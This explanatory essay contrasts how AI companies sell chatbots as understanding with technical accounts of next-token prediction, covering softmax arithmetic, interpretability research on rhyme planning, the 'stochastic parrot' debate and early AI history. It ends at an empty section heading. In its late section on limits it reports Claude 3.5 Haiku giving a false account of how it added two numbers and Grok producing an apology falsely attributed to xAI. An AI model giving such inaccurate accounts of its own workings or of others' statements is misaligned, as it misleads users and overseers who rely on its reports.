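# Selling AI as understanding and creative, and describing it as text prediction

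## Two descriptions of the same product

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on language models, which are neural networks that assign probabilities to what comes next in a text and can generate new text from those probabilities. The companies that sell these chatbots tell customers that the models understand them and help them create. Technical accounts, many by the same companies, describe the models as software that predicts text one small piece at a time. People disagree about how true each description is, and about whether the more human-sounding one earns the companies trust or money they would not otherwise get.

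### A condolence letter

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that a colleague's father has died. She says that she met him twice and that he kept bees, and she asks for a short condolence letter that doesn't sound stiff. A few seconds later, she has a 150-word letter that mentions the bees.

Companies advertise this kind of help as collaboration. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* called a new model "our most capable writing collaborator yet", able to turn rough ideas into "compelling, resonant writing with literary depth and rhythm". *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, the launch text for a September 2026 model, promised "substantial improvements in understanding user intent". Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026), about a feature that links Gemini to a user's email and photos, said that the best assistants "know you". An advertisement about the letter in this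 style might say that she shared a memory, and the assistant understood what she wanted to say and helped her find the words.

An engineer who looked up the same exchange would find a short record. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, shows a sample for the request "Say hello in one sentence", sent to GPT-6.2 Astra. The record contains an identifier, a time stamp, the text of the reply, the reason generation ended ("stop"), and a count of 19 input tokens and 10 output tokens. Language models take in and produce text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words, so the condolence letter would appear in the log as roughly 200 output tokens. Reasoning models also produce tokens that don't appear in the answer, and OpenAI bills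 for those too. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, a sales page, lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those rates, the letter costs a developer about one cent, and 600 reasoning tokens used to produce it would add another three.

Nothing in the record shows whether the letter is tactful. The sample doesn't even have a field for whether the reply did what the user asked, and arguably it didn't, because "Hello! How can I assist you today?" is two sentences. The advertisement omits the hidden tokens and the role of chance. A second, identical request might well have produced a different letter.

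### What the log counts

The model generates text by predicting the next token. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a tutorial for developers, shows some of these probabilities. Asked to complete "My least favorite TV", a small model, GPT-4o mini, gave "show" 56% and "My" 44%. "My" was presumably an option because the model could also answer by repeating the sentence from the start. On models that accept the setting, developers can adjust the "temperature" to make the choice of token more or less random.

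The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In OpenAI's public explanation, which uses the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", the model's early guesses are close to random, and training adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts likelier words such as "right" or "around". Post-training then changes the model's behaviour. Google's *An overview of the Gemini app* describes two steps, one using examples of excellent answers and the other using scores from a second model trained on human ratings. Post-training is why a chatbot answers the woman with a letter instead of, say, continuing her message in her own voice. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives much the same outline and says that the full story is more complex.

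The same document can use both descriptions, so they don't divide neatly between marketing departments and engineers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, a help article for the general public, uses them in adjoining sentences. It describes ChatGPT as "designed to understand and respond to user questions and instructions" and explains that the model produces its response by predicting "one word at a time". The article also combines the two, stating that the model learns how words appear together and "uses that understanding to predict the next most likely word". Here "understanding" seems to mean the patterns that the model has learned, which is much less than a customer might suppose. Since the April 2025 version, OpenAI has added coding and multi-step tasks to the list of uses but left these sentences unchanged.

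The developer tutorial also mixes the two descriptions. It refers to the model's "confidence" and to the options it "considered". In one exercise, the model had to judge whether a short article on the mathematician Ada Lovelace contained enough information to answer certain questions. For one question that the article only partly covered, the model answered "True" with a probability above 99%. OpenAI added a warning that this confidence measures certainty in the classification, not whether the classification is correct. Engineers need that explanation, but advertisements that call a model confident will rarely include it.

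Google's launch announcement, *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023), claims that Gemini can "understand, explain and generate high-quality code". Petersen, in *The Effects of Anthropomorphic Linguistic Framing on the Online Sentence Processing*, credits this much-quoted line to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but it appears in the part signed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis followed it with some evidence, citing two coding benchmarks and an estimate that AlphaCode 2, a system that uses a specialised version of Gemini, does better than 85% of entrants in programming competitions. A reader can take "understand" as shorthand for results like these or as a claim about a mind. OpenAI's *Completions*, another reference page, gives the engineer's description, in which a model receives a prompt and returns "predicted completions".

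### Wording, design and demand

Choosing between "writing collaborator" and "predicted completion" is a choice of framing, meaning the words and comparisons that highlight some features of a thing and suggest how to judge it. The first term encourages people to compare the product with a colleague and consider its taste and tact, while the second encourages them to compare it with phone keyboard suggestions and consider how fast it is and how often it gets the word wrong.

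Anthropomorphic description is wording that gives a system human traits. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) sorts such wording into partly overlapping categories of perception ("the model sees"), emotion ("cares about"), cognition ("figures out") and intention ("wants"). Nearly all the advertising quoted above uses cognitive wording. OpenAI and Google promise understanding and knowledge, but none of the quoted lines claims that the model cares about anyone.

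Anthropomorphic design is a separate matter. It consists of human-like features in the product itself, such as a name, a voice or the use of "I". The linguist Emily Bender and the computing researcher Nanna Inie count the chat window among these features. They argue in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026) that companies describe their systems as conversation partners and then make design choices that support the illusion. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI when she wrote *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* (2025), agrees at least that design matters. She writes that how "alive" a model feels depends a lot on the examples, tone and boundaries the company chooses in post-training. Google lists among Gemini's known limitations that its replies may suggest opinions or emotions, and has guidelines for how Gemini should represent itself.

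The research literature does not always distinguish how a product is described from how it is designed. One definition collected in *Humanizing Machines* (2025) uses "anthropomorphism" both for people's habit of attributing human traits to objects and for the human-like design that encourages it. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) reports Shevlin's proposal to reserve "anthropomorphic" for the users' response and use "anthropomimetic" for the system's features. The distinction matters when interpreting experiments, because giving a chatbot a human name tests its design, while rewriting its brochure tests its description. Either change could affect buyers even if the other has no effect.

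Legibility is how easily an outsider can tell what a product is, what it is for and what to compare it with. The letter-writer may understand what the chatbot does and still prefer to write by hand, so a legible product won't necessarily sell. Purchase intention is how likely people say they are to buy something, usually on a rating scale. Willingness to pay is the highest price they would accept, which researchers measure by stated prices, bids or actual purchases. Someone can rate their intention to buy at six out of seven and still be unwilling to pay five dollars a month.

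### Accuracy, persuasion and deception

People arguing about how AI is sold often don't separate whether a description is accurate, whether it persuades, and whether it persuades by misleading. Each question requires different evidence. Judging accuracy requires looking at how models work and what they can do. Testing persuasion requires comparing what buyers do when the wording changes but the product stays the same. Establishing deception also requires knowing what buyers came to believe, whether that belief was false, and whether it led them to buy.

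An accurate description can sell a product. Google says it uses language models to autocomplete sentences in Gmail, which is correct and tells anyone who has used email what the feature is for. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra to developers by the million tokens, and the token is about as literal a unit as the industry has. But the same sales page also offers "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment", so we can't tell from sales alone which words attracted customers.

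A false description can also fail to sell a product. If a firm advertised its condolence-letter chatbot as having lost its own father, most grieving people would probably find the claim absurd and close the page. A company's use of a doubtful phrase is not evidence that the phrase works.

The hardest cases are those where a false description doesn't mislead the buyer or an accurate one does. Suppose a programmer buys Gemini because Google says that it understands code. The programmer takes this to mean only that the tool can explain an unfamiliar function and find the bug in it, which it can. A philosopher might still deny that Gemini understands anything. If the philosopher is right, Google's statement was false, but the programmer got what they paid for. A deflationary description, such as "it only predicts text", presents a system as less than it may seem. Without "only", this is a fair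 account of how the output arises, but someone who concludes from it that a language model cannot do serious programming is mistaken. OpenAI quotes a score of 74% for GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark.

### The critics and the companies

Bender and Inie argue that human-like language "over-sells a system which is likely to under-deliver", encourages misplaced trust and draws attention away from the people who built the system and should answer for it. They prefer to say what a model is "good for" rather than what it is "good at", since the latter suggests that the model has skills. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) make a similar case in *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone*, written for EPIC, an American privacy group, and say that developers play up the autonomy and abilities of their systems to shore up revenue. They argue that a model strings likely words together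 without grasping what they mean, so errors are inevitable, and that talk of understanding leads users to weigh its output as if it came from a person with empathy and a sense of responsibility. They would write that a chatbot "produced inconsistent outputs" where a journalist might write that it changed its mind. Petersen offers some experimental support for the concern about responsibility. In an eye-tracking study, readers assigned less responsibility to the company that made an AI system when the wording made the system the agent.

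The companies argue that ordinary words help buyers understand what a product does. Jang writes that familiar words such as "think" and "remember" help less technical people follow what is happening. Jang admits being drawn to exact terms such as "logit biases" and "context windows", and half-jokingly blames this for OpenAI's bad product names. GPT-6 Astra has a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, which is the amount of text it can work with in one request, but that number doesn't help the letter-writer decide whether to trust it with a note to a bereaved colleague. From "It understands what you ask", she at least learns that she can type a request in plain English. OpenAI does not want to give its assistant a made-up life story, romantic interests or a "fear" of death, which Jang thinks would invite unhealthy dependence and confusion. But Jang also finds constant reminders that ChatGPT is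 "just" a language model tiresome and distracting, and thinks that many of the people who say "please" and "thank you" to it know quite well how it works.

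## What "predicting the next word" explains and what it leaves out

A chatbot writes the condolence letter by running a short procedure about 200 times, once for each token. The procedure is simple enough to work through by hand, but it doesn't explain how the model arrives at its probabilities, which is what most of the disagreement about "just text prediction" is about.

### One token of the letter

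The software first splits the text so far into tokens. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the notes for a public lecture to mathematicians, Williamson (2026) splits "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, including two for "tickled" and three for "echidna".

The network converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, which combine information from different places in the text. It then gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The scores can be any positive or negative numbers, so a formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

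pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. Suppose the letter so far reads "I remember him telling me about his". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the vocabulary has only four tokens, with these made-up scores:

| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
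| bees | 5.1 | 68.5% | 89.8% |
| hives | 3.9 | 20.6% | 8.1% |
| garden | 3.2 | 10.2% | 2.0% |
| motorbike | 0.4 | 0.6% | 0.007% |

At a temperature of 1, the four exponentials are 164.0, 49.4, 24.5 and 1.5. They add up to 239.4, so the probability of "bees" is 164.0 divided by 239.4, or 68.5%. Halving the temperature doubles every score before the exponential is taken, which squares the ratio between any two probabilities. "Bees" goes from 3.3 times as likely as "hives" to 11 times as likely.

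The software then draws one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. At a temperature of 1, "motorbike" would come up about once in 160 letters, and at 0.5 about once in 13,500. Once the word is in the text, later predictions depend on it, so the next sentence might well describe a motorbike that the dead man never owned.

Developers can also have the software always choose the most likely token, or discard unlikely tokens before choosing one at random. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, calls these rules the decoding policy and distinguishes them from what the model has learned. The same model can seem cautious in one product and erratic in another because the two companies chose different settings.

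The network can process all the tokens of the woman's request at once, but this loop requires a new pass for every token of the reply. Williamson gives this as the reason output tokens usually cost more than input tokens. For GPT-6 Astra, they cost five times as much.

### What pretraining rewards

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, generated text in much the same way in 1948. He opened a book at random, read until he found the word he had just written, and copied down the word that came after it. Then he repeated the process with the new word. One result, which included the phrase "frontal attack on an English writer", was grammatical for a few words at a time but had no overall meaning.

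Looking further back than one word would help, but counting soon fails. When Williamson searched Google for "tickled an echidna", it found no pages containing those three words. Most sentences of any length are new, so a useful model must give sensible probabilities to sequences nobody has written before, which a table of phrase counts can't do.

Pretraining gets there by adjusting the network's internal numbers, or parameters, to reduce a quantity called the loss. This is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

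L = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

If the sentence about the beekeeper appeared in the training text and continued with "hives", the loss for that token at a temperature of 1 would be −ln 0.206, or 1.58. It would be 0.38 for "bees" and 5.08 for "motorbike". The training software calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it, and repeats the process on more text. Williamson describes a small network trained on Shakespeare that produced mostly random letters after 200 such steps. After 2,400 steps, it continued "To be or not" with "to be some of you shall know".

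The loss can't fall to zero, because nobody can always guess what a writer will put next. It also measures how closely the model's predictions match the training text, not whether the text is true. If many web pages repeat a false story about a celebrity, a model that predicts those pages well will give the false story a high probability. Williamson writes that a raw pretrained model is about as likely to insult, lie or produce gibberish as the part of the internet it learned from.

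A model that predicts one token at a time can still write a coherent page. The probability of a document is the product of its next-token probabilities, so a model that got every one of those exactly right would also produce whole documents with the right frequencies. Real models are only approximately right, but *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that if some test can tell a model's next several tokens from genuine text, that test can be used to lower the model's loss. Lowering the one-token loss therefore also pushes the model towards longer passages that resemble real ones. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any company's training lowers the loss far enough to achieve this, and the passages need only resemble the training text, including its errors.

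### After post-training

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2022) illustrates what post-training changes with an invented politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public adores and half detests. A raw model asked to complete "Boris Frump is a" might be equally likely to produce a compliment or a crude insult. If human raters have been told to favour neutral answers, training on their ratings will make "well-known politician" the likely completion. The raw model in effect predicts which words usually come next in human writing, and Shanahan suggests that after post-training it predicts which words come next among those the raters would approve of.

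Shanahan described the result as a model of human language that had been "slightly skewed". That may have been fair for 2022, but companies now also train models on answers that software can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and this can shift the probabilities a lot. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyses a very simple case, where a model must multiply a string of 1s and −1s. Some of its pretraining examples show the working, and others give only the answer.

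Suppose 10% of the model's attempts show the working and are correct. The other 90% are guesses, and half of those are correct. If developers keep only the correct attempts and train the model on them, the training data will contain 10 worked answers for every 45 correct guesses, so the share of worked answers rises from 10% to 18%. A second round raises it to 31% and a third to 47%. The paper proves that the first round is equivalent to ordinary next-token prediction on a mixture with a different share of worked answers. So the model is still predicting the next token, but the text it now predicts is a selection of its own successful attempts.

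Both kinds of post-training change the parameters that hold what the model learned in pretraining. Lin therefore objects to the common view of post-training as a safety filter added to a neutral core, although many products also have separate filters.

The phrase "statistically likely text" is therefore ambiguous. The condolence letter is likely only according to a model whose probabilities have been reshaped by ratings and checked answers, not as what the average web page would contain after the woman's message. Even then, the individual tokens are far more likely than the whole letter. If each of its 200 tokens had a probability of 68.5%, the chance of getting that exact letter would be about one in 10³³.

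Williams and Tobin-Miyaji write that language models "merely produce the most likely outputs" based on their training data. They also mention the human workers who train models to sound friendly and knowledgeable, so they know the data includes more than web pages. But once "training data" includes expert examples, ratings and thousands of checked solutions, we can no longer infer much from their description about what a model can't do.

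### Procedure, objective and mechanism

"It predicts the next token" can describe how the software produces output, by drawing one token at a time from a set of probabilities. It can also describe the pretraining objective, which is to give the actual next token a high probability. Neither settles how the network computes those probabilities, though people often take the phrase to mean that it must work by recalling which words tend to go together. A student who fills in the last line of a proof may have memorised the page or worked out the answer, and would write the same line either way.

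Williamson illustrates this with a page from Robin Hartshorne's textbook *Algebraic Geometry*, with one symbol covered. Someone who has never studied mathematics would have little idea what the symbol was. A mathematician could tell from the paragraph that it names a point, and one who knew some geometry and had read the previous page could be nearly certain which point. A model that predicted such symbols well would need some way of getting the geometry right. Williamson concludes that a very good predictor must have "some sort of understanding", but this is a further claim that depends on what we mean by "understanding".

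One of Anthropic's researchers gives a much smaller example in a comment on *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. When asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Anthropic's model Claude answers "An astronomer". To give "An" a higher probability than "A", the network needs some information about the word that follows. Training on one token at a time can therefore reward a network for computing something about later tokens.

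Researchers have begun to look for such computations directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a second network to imitate part of Haiku's computation using 30 million "features", patterns of activity that tend to appear with a recognisable topic or word. They then traced which features affected which others on a given prompt, and tested the resulting diagram by turning features up or down in Haiku itself.

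Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", which it could do by memorising a similar sentence. The researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals and made "Austin" more likely. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found that a direct route from Dallas to Austin, more like a simple association, contributed to the answer.

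### Choosing the rhyme first

The study's best-known result concerns poetry. The researchers gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise the line and choose a rhyme only at the end.

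The "rabbit" features might have been active without affecting the line, so the researchers suppressed them. Haiku then wrote a line ending in "habit", with different words leading up to it. The researchers also inserted features for "green" or "rabbit" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and 70% of the new lines ended with the inserted word. One poem about moonlight, which had originally ended with "night", now continued "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

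This is good evidence that a next-token predictor can settle on a later word and write towards it, but not that models always do so. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and they say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. The second network is an imperfect copy, so the interventions on Haiku itself matter more than the diagram. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders can't repeat the experiment because Haiku is proprietary.

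Maar and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in 23 downloadable models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They measured how a model's internal activity at the end of a line differed between rhyme sounds, then added that difference to push the model from one sound to another. In one example, the first line ended in "wing", and the model originally followed it with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they pushed the model towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

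Maar and colleagues also tested whether models prepare for a line's ending while writing the middle of it. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word with nothing to show that it was part of a rhyme. All the models returned to the original rhyme sound more often than expected by chance. Larger models and post-trained models generally did better. They call this kind of planning "a universal mechanism".

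Two other studies from 2026 give reasons to be more careful with the word "planning". In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if an internal representation both causes a later word and shapes the words before it. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, an open model family, met this standard on a simple task. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", its active features for "accountant" helped to produce "an" instead of "a". In couplets, the researchers could often change the rhyme by altering features at the end of the first line, but the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't make it any easier to reach. The model usually began the second line with little preparation and retrieved the rhyme sound from earlier in the text as it neared the end.

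Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguish information present in a network from information the network uses. In the largest model of each of three open families, they could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. Swapping in activity from a couplet with a different rhyme changed the ending in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, where the new rhyme appeared up to 63% of the time. That figure comes from five pairs of prompts and could easily be off by 15 percentage points. The other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, kept using the last word of the first line as they wrote.

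These results are more compatible than they first appear. Maar and colleagues mostly pushed models towards a rhyme sound, usually by intervening at the last word of the first line. Intervening at the line break had a strong effect in only two models, one of them Gemma-3-27B. So open models commonly track the sound they will need, but fewer seem to choose a particular word before the line begins. Models also don't carry a detailed plan for everything they write. In ordinary prose, Ma and Rui's method for predicting the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from general word frequencies.

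Hanna and Ameisen hypothesise that post-training may encourage planning. In pretraining, each prediction starts from the real text, so if the model favours "a" before "accountant", the training software supplies the correct "an" before the next prediction. When a model learns from its own output, a bad choice stays in the text and can spoil what follows. This possibility is one reason not to judge today's chatbots by the pretraining objective alone.

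### "Stochastic parrots" and "autocomplete"

The people who coined the best-known phrases for the idea that AI "only predicts text" were usually arguing about something more specific. "Stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), published more than a year before ChatGPT. "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part. The paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of words from its training data according to how they combine, "without any reference to meaning".

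"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a model's output can seem coherent because the reader supplies the intention. People interpret language by working out what the other person believes and intends, and they do this automatically, even when nobody meant anything by the text. The paper also argues that the model couldn't have learned to mean anything, because its training data contained only the forms of words and not what the words were about. Whether that argument succeeds is a question for philosophers of language.

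On this basis, Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned that fluent text would spread the prejudices in the training data, and that readers would assume a person was accountable for its content. They also thought researchers were wasting effort on getting models to pass language tests, because some models had passed by exploiting accidental clues in the questions. None of these warnings depends on a model performing badly, since one that wrote excellent rhyming verse could still spread stereotypes.

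But "haphazardly stitching together" also sounds like a claim about what happens inside the model, and as a general description it doesn't fit the later evidence. A system that changes the middle of a line to suit a different ending isn't joining fragments haphazardly. The paper was about earlier models such as BERT and GPT-3, though, and the tools for looking inside models were much less developed then.

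*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) observes that people now apply the phrase "stochastic parrot" to models very different from those in the original paper. It defines a "strong" version of the claim, in which surface patterns, such as which tokens tend to occur together, ultimately explain everything a model does. It tests this version with tasks resembling invented languages, and argues that such explanations become hard to maintain if models consistently respond as meaning would predict. The strong version is easier to test than the original claim about meaning and intent, and evidence against it wouldn't refute what Bender, Gebru and colleagues said about bias or accountability.

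The phrase "glorified autocomplete" compares language models to a product that most people already know. It describes the output procedure quite well, since both systems take some text and estimate what comes next. It also reminds people that a model can produce a fluent false sentence as easily as a fluent true one. But it is a poor guide to ability, since language models can write computer programs and phone keyboards can't.

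Lin adds that the comparison confuses a model with the product built around it. In many products, the software treats some of the model's output as a command, such as a database search, and adds the result to the text before the next prediction. The model still predicts the next token each time, but the system can look things up and act on what it finds. Lin sees the same confusion in an academic publisher's guidance, which warns that language models can produce content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". The warning is true, but an editor would learn more by asking which tools the system used and whether anyone checked the result.

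Shanahan was mainly concerned with how people talk about language models. *Talking About Large Language Models* advises readers who are tempted to use words like "knows" and "believes" to keep reminding themselves what a model does. Given "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a model in effect estimates which words usually come next. It follows the same procedure for a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed, even though the first answer is true of the world and the second is true only of a novel.

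Many readers took this to mean that a chatbot is *just* a next-token predictor and so can't have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan denies having meant that and regrets some of the wording, such as saying that many intelligent tasks could be "reduced to" next-token prediction instead of "cast as" it. In Shanahan's view, "belief" fits a bare model poorly, fits a simple chatbot somewhat better, and needs fewer caveats as a system gains images, tools or a body. Many of today's chatbots can search the web and run code, so by that standard the word already fits them better than it fits a simple chatbot. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), which Shanahan co-wrote, says that current models are "surely more than" stochastic parrots but finds little reason to take seriously their claims to be conscious.

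The main problem with calling a language model "just" a next-token predictor is the word "just", which implies that the description leaves out nothing important. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024) ask why people who say this don't go further and say that the model is just crunching numbers. The obvious answer is that "number cruncher" leaves out what the numbers are for, which is predicting tokens. But "token predictor" may also leave out something important, and we have to look at the system to find out. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the mistake the "Redescription Fallacy". Someone describes a system in low-level terms, such as linear algebra or next-token prediction, and concludes from the description alone that it can't model some mental ability. The same reasoning would show that a calculator can't add,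 because it only switches transistors on and off.

### What follows about limits

The procedure explains why a model can produce an unlikely word such as "motorbike". Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so every token remains possible unless the software discards the unlikely ones. The basic loop also has no step that compares the text with the world. A company that wants facts checked has to train the model to check them or build the check into the product, and neither method will catch every error.

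Williams and Tobin-Miyaji are right that errors are inevitable, in the sense that a model used often enough will eventually get something wrong, but that doesn't mean errors are frequent. In the example above, changing only the temperature made the motorbike about 80 times rarer. Someone deciding whether to use a chatbot for medical questions needs to know its error rate on medical questions, which they can't work out from the softmax formula.

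Multiplying per-token probabilities gives the chance that a text is free of mistakes only if mistakes are independent of one another and nothing later in the text corrects them. Under those assumptions, if each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a mistake, a 200-token letter would be free of mistakes 82% of the time and a 5,000-token report less than 1% of the time. The second assumption fails when a system runs its program, gets an error message and fixes the bug.

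Prediction doesn't imply bland or copied output either. Lin points out that a model learns a range of possible continuations, and the cautious "assistant voice" comes largely from choices about settings and instructions. Models do sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, but establishing that requires comparing the texts. Shanahan already accepted in 2022 that next-token prediction was enough to solve some reasoning problems that weren't in the training data, though unreliably. By 2026, Williamson was telling mathematicians to expect such models to change their working lives.

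The prediction account is perhaps most useful when a chatbot appears to be explaining itself. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. Inside the network, one group of features had estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. Asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anyone who had read a lot of arithmetic lessons would be likely to give that explanation, but it wasn't an accurate report of what the network had done.

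Journalists and lawyers have run into the same problem. In January 2026, several news outlets reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had apologised after its chatbot Grok generated sexualised images of children. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) explains that xAI had issued no such statement. A user had asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology", and Grok had produced one, including the claim that xAI was reviewing its safeguards. A reporter who thought of the post as a prediction of what a corporate apology would say would have known to check with xAI.

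Ball also describes a copyright lawsuit in which publishers quoted Gemini's statement that its training data included N. K. Jemisin's novel *The Fifth Season*. Gemini can't look through its training data to check, whereas a person usually knows whether they have read a book. Its answer may still have some value, since Lindsey and colleagues found features in Haiku that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. But a model can produce a confident "yes" about a novel even if its training data included only reviews of it. The publishers' lawyers say they also got Gemini to reproduce long passages word for word, which is much better evidence.

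## How words for thinking entered computing and the press

Computer scientists used words for thinking to describe programs decades before anyone sold chatbots. By the 1970s, at least one of them had publicly objected to the practice.

### Naming the field

In August 1955, four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. One of them, Claude Shannon, had generated text from a book one word at a time seven years earlier. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) called the subject "artificial intelligence". It proposed a two-month study by ten people, based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it.

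The seven topics they listed had little in common, and included neural networks, the use of language, and a theory of how much work a calculation requires. Under "Randomness and Creativity", they suggested that creative thinking might be competent but unimaginative thinking plus some randomness guided by intuition. They called this idea "fairly attractive and yet clearly incomplete".

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the name was a marketing term from the start. In Bender's account, the four needed a name that would cover these varied problems and appeal to funders, and they wanted to distance themselves from similar work that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and others were doing under the name "cybernetics". Bender adds that calling the central claim a conjecture let them avoid defending it or defining "learning" and "intelligence". But "conjecture" is also the accurate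 word for an unproven claim, and a machine could simulate intelligence without having it.

John McCarthy, who chose the name, remembered a different motive. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he describes editing a collection of papers with Shannon, who wanted a modest title and ruled out any phrase suggesting machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the papers "pedestrian" and decided that the workshop's name should "nail the flag to the mast". He was writing from memory and warned that a proper account would need a historian.

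The two explanations are compatible, because a name that states an ambition also advertises it. It isn't clear how much the advertising helped, since the researchers asked for $15,000 and got $7,500. But McCarthy credited the workshop with drawing engineers' attention to the field, and recalled that a 1958 proposal for an AI laboratory met with enthusiasm "rather than with a blank stare". Allen Newell and Herbert Simon preferred to call their work "complex information processing" and kept that name for some years. They were among the few people at Dartmouth who had results from a working program, so the duller name can't have held them back much.

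### ELIZA's users

Joseph Weizenbaum published the chatbot ELIZA in 1966. It followed a short list of rules. If a user typed "You hate me", the program swapped the pronouns, added a stock phrase and replied "What makes you think I hate you?" If the message contained "everybody", it could reply "Who in particular are you thinking of?" The best-known version, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist. Such therapists often turn a client's statements back into questions, so the program needed almost no information about the world.

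Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the program's rules to realise that it understood nothing. But Bender recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it, and that professional psychologists talked excitedly about using it to offer therapy to more people. Researchers now use "the ELIZA effect" to mean people's tendency to attribute understanding to a computer that produces fluent language.

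The story about the secretary is weaker evidence than it may seem, because people also keep their diaries private without believing that a diary understands them. The psychologists' reaction is more worrying, because they were considering the program for patients. Both reactions seem to have come mostly from the program's design. ELIZA took turns in a conversation, called itself "I" and played a familiar role, but Weizenbaum wasn't advertising it as understanding anyone.

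Gleick's *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, a review of two books that include a history of ELIZA, describes two essays that the biologist Richard Dawkins published in May 2026 about his long conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Dawkins had given Claude the text of an unfinished novel and was so moved by its response that he replied, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" Gleick thinks that Dawkins "appears to have gone a bit mad". Dawkins had far more to go on than ELIZA's users did, since no set of pronoun swaps could produce intelligent comments on a novel. But he drew a conclusion about consciousness from evidence of literary ability.

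### A loop called UNDERSTAND

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI programmers were giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". In a passage that the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces, he wrote that a programmer who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". The name may mislead many people, he wrote, "most prominently himself". He thought the programmer should call the loop "G0034" instead, and then try to convince someone that G0034 does some part of understanding.

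The essay *Truly Part of You* gives another of McDermott's examples. Some programs stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking an item labelled HAPPINESS to one labelled STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames the second item G1073, the program has recorded only that happiness is a G1073, which McDermott said "looks much more dubious". The computer does the same thing in both cases, so any extra meaning in the English label comes from the person reading it.

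Under McDermott's test, a programmer can still use the word "understand" by showing what G0034 does. The "Texas" features that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku pass the test because replacing them with the "California" features changed the model's answer. The answer would have changed even if the researchers had called the two sets G0034 and G0035.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later revived McDermott's phrase for such names, "wishful mnemonics", and Bender and Inie apply it to the current vocabulary of AI. Their examples include "reasoning", "skills" and "chain of thought", the usual term for the working a model writes out before its answer. They also object to "ignore", because they say only something that can pay attention can ignore anything. That seems too strict, since an engineer can say that a thermostat ignores humidity without anyone concluding that it can pay attention.

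### Watson and "cognitive computing"

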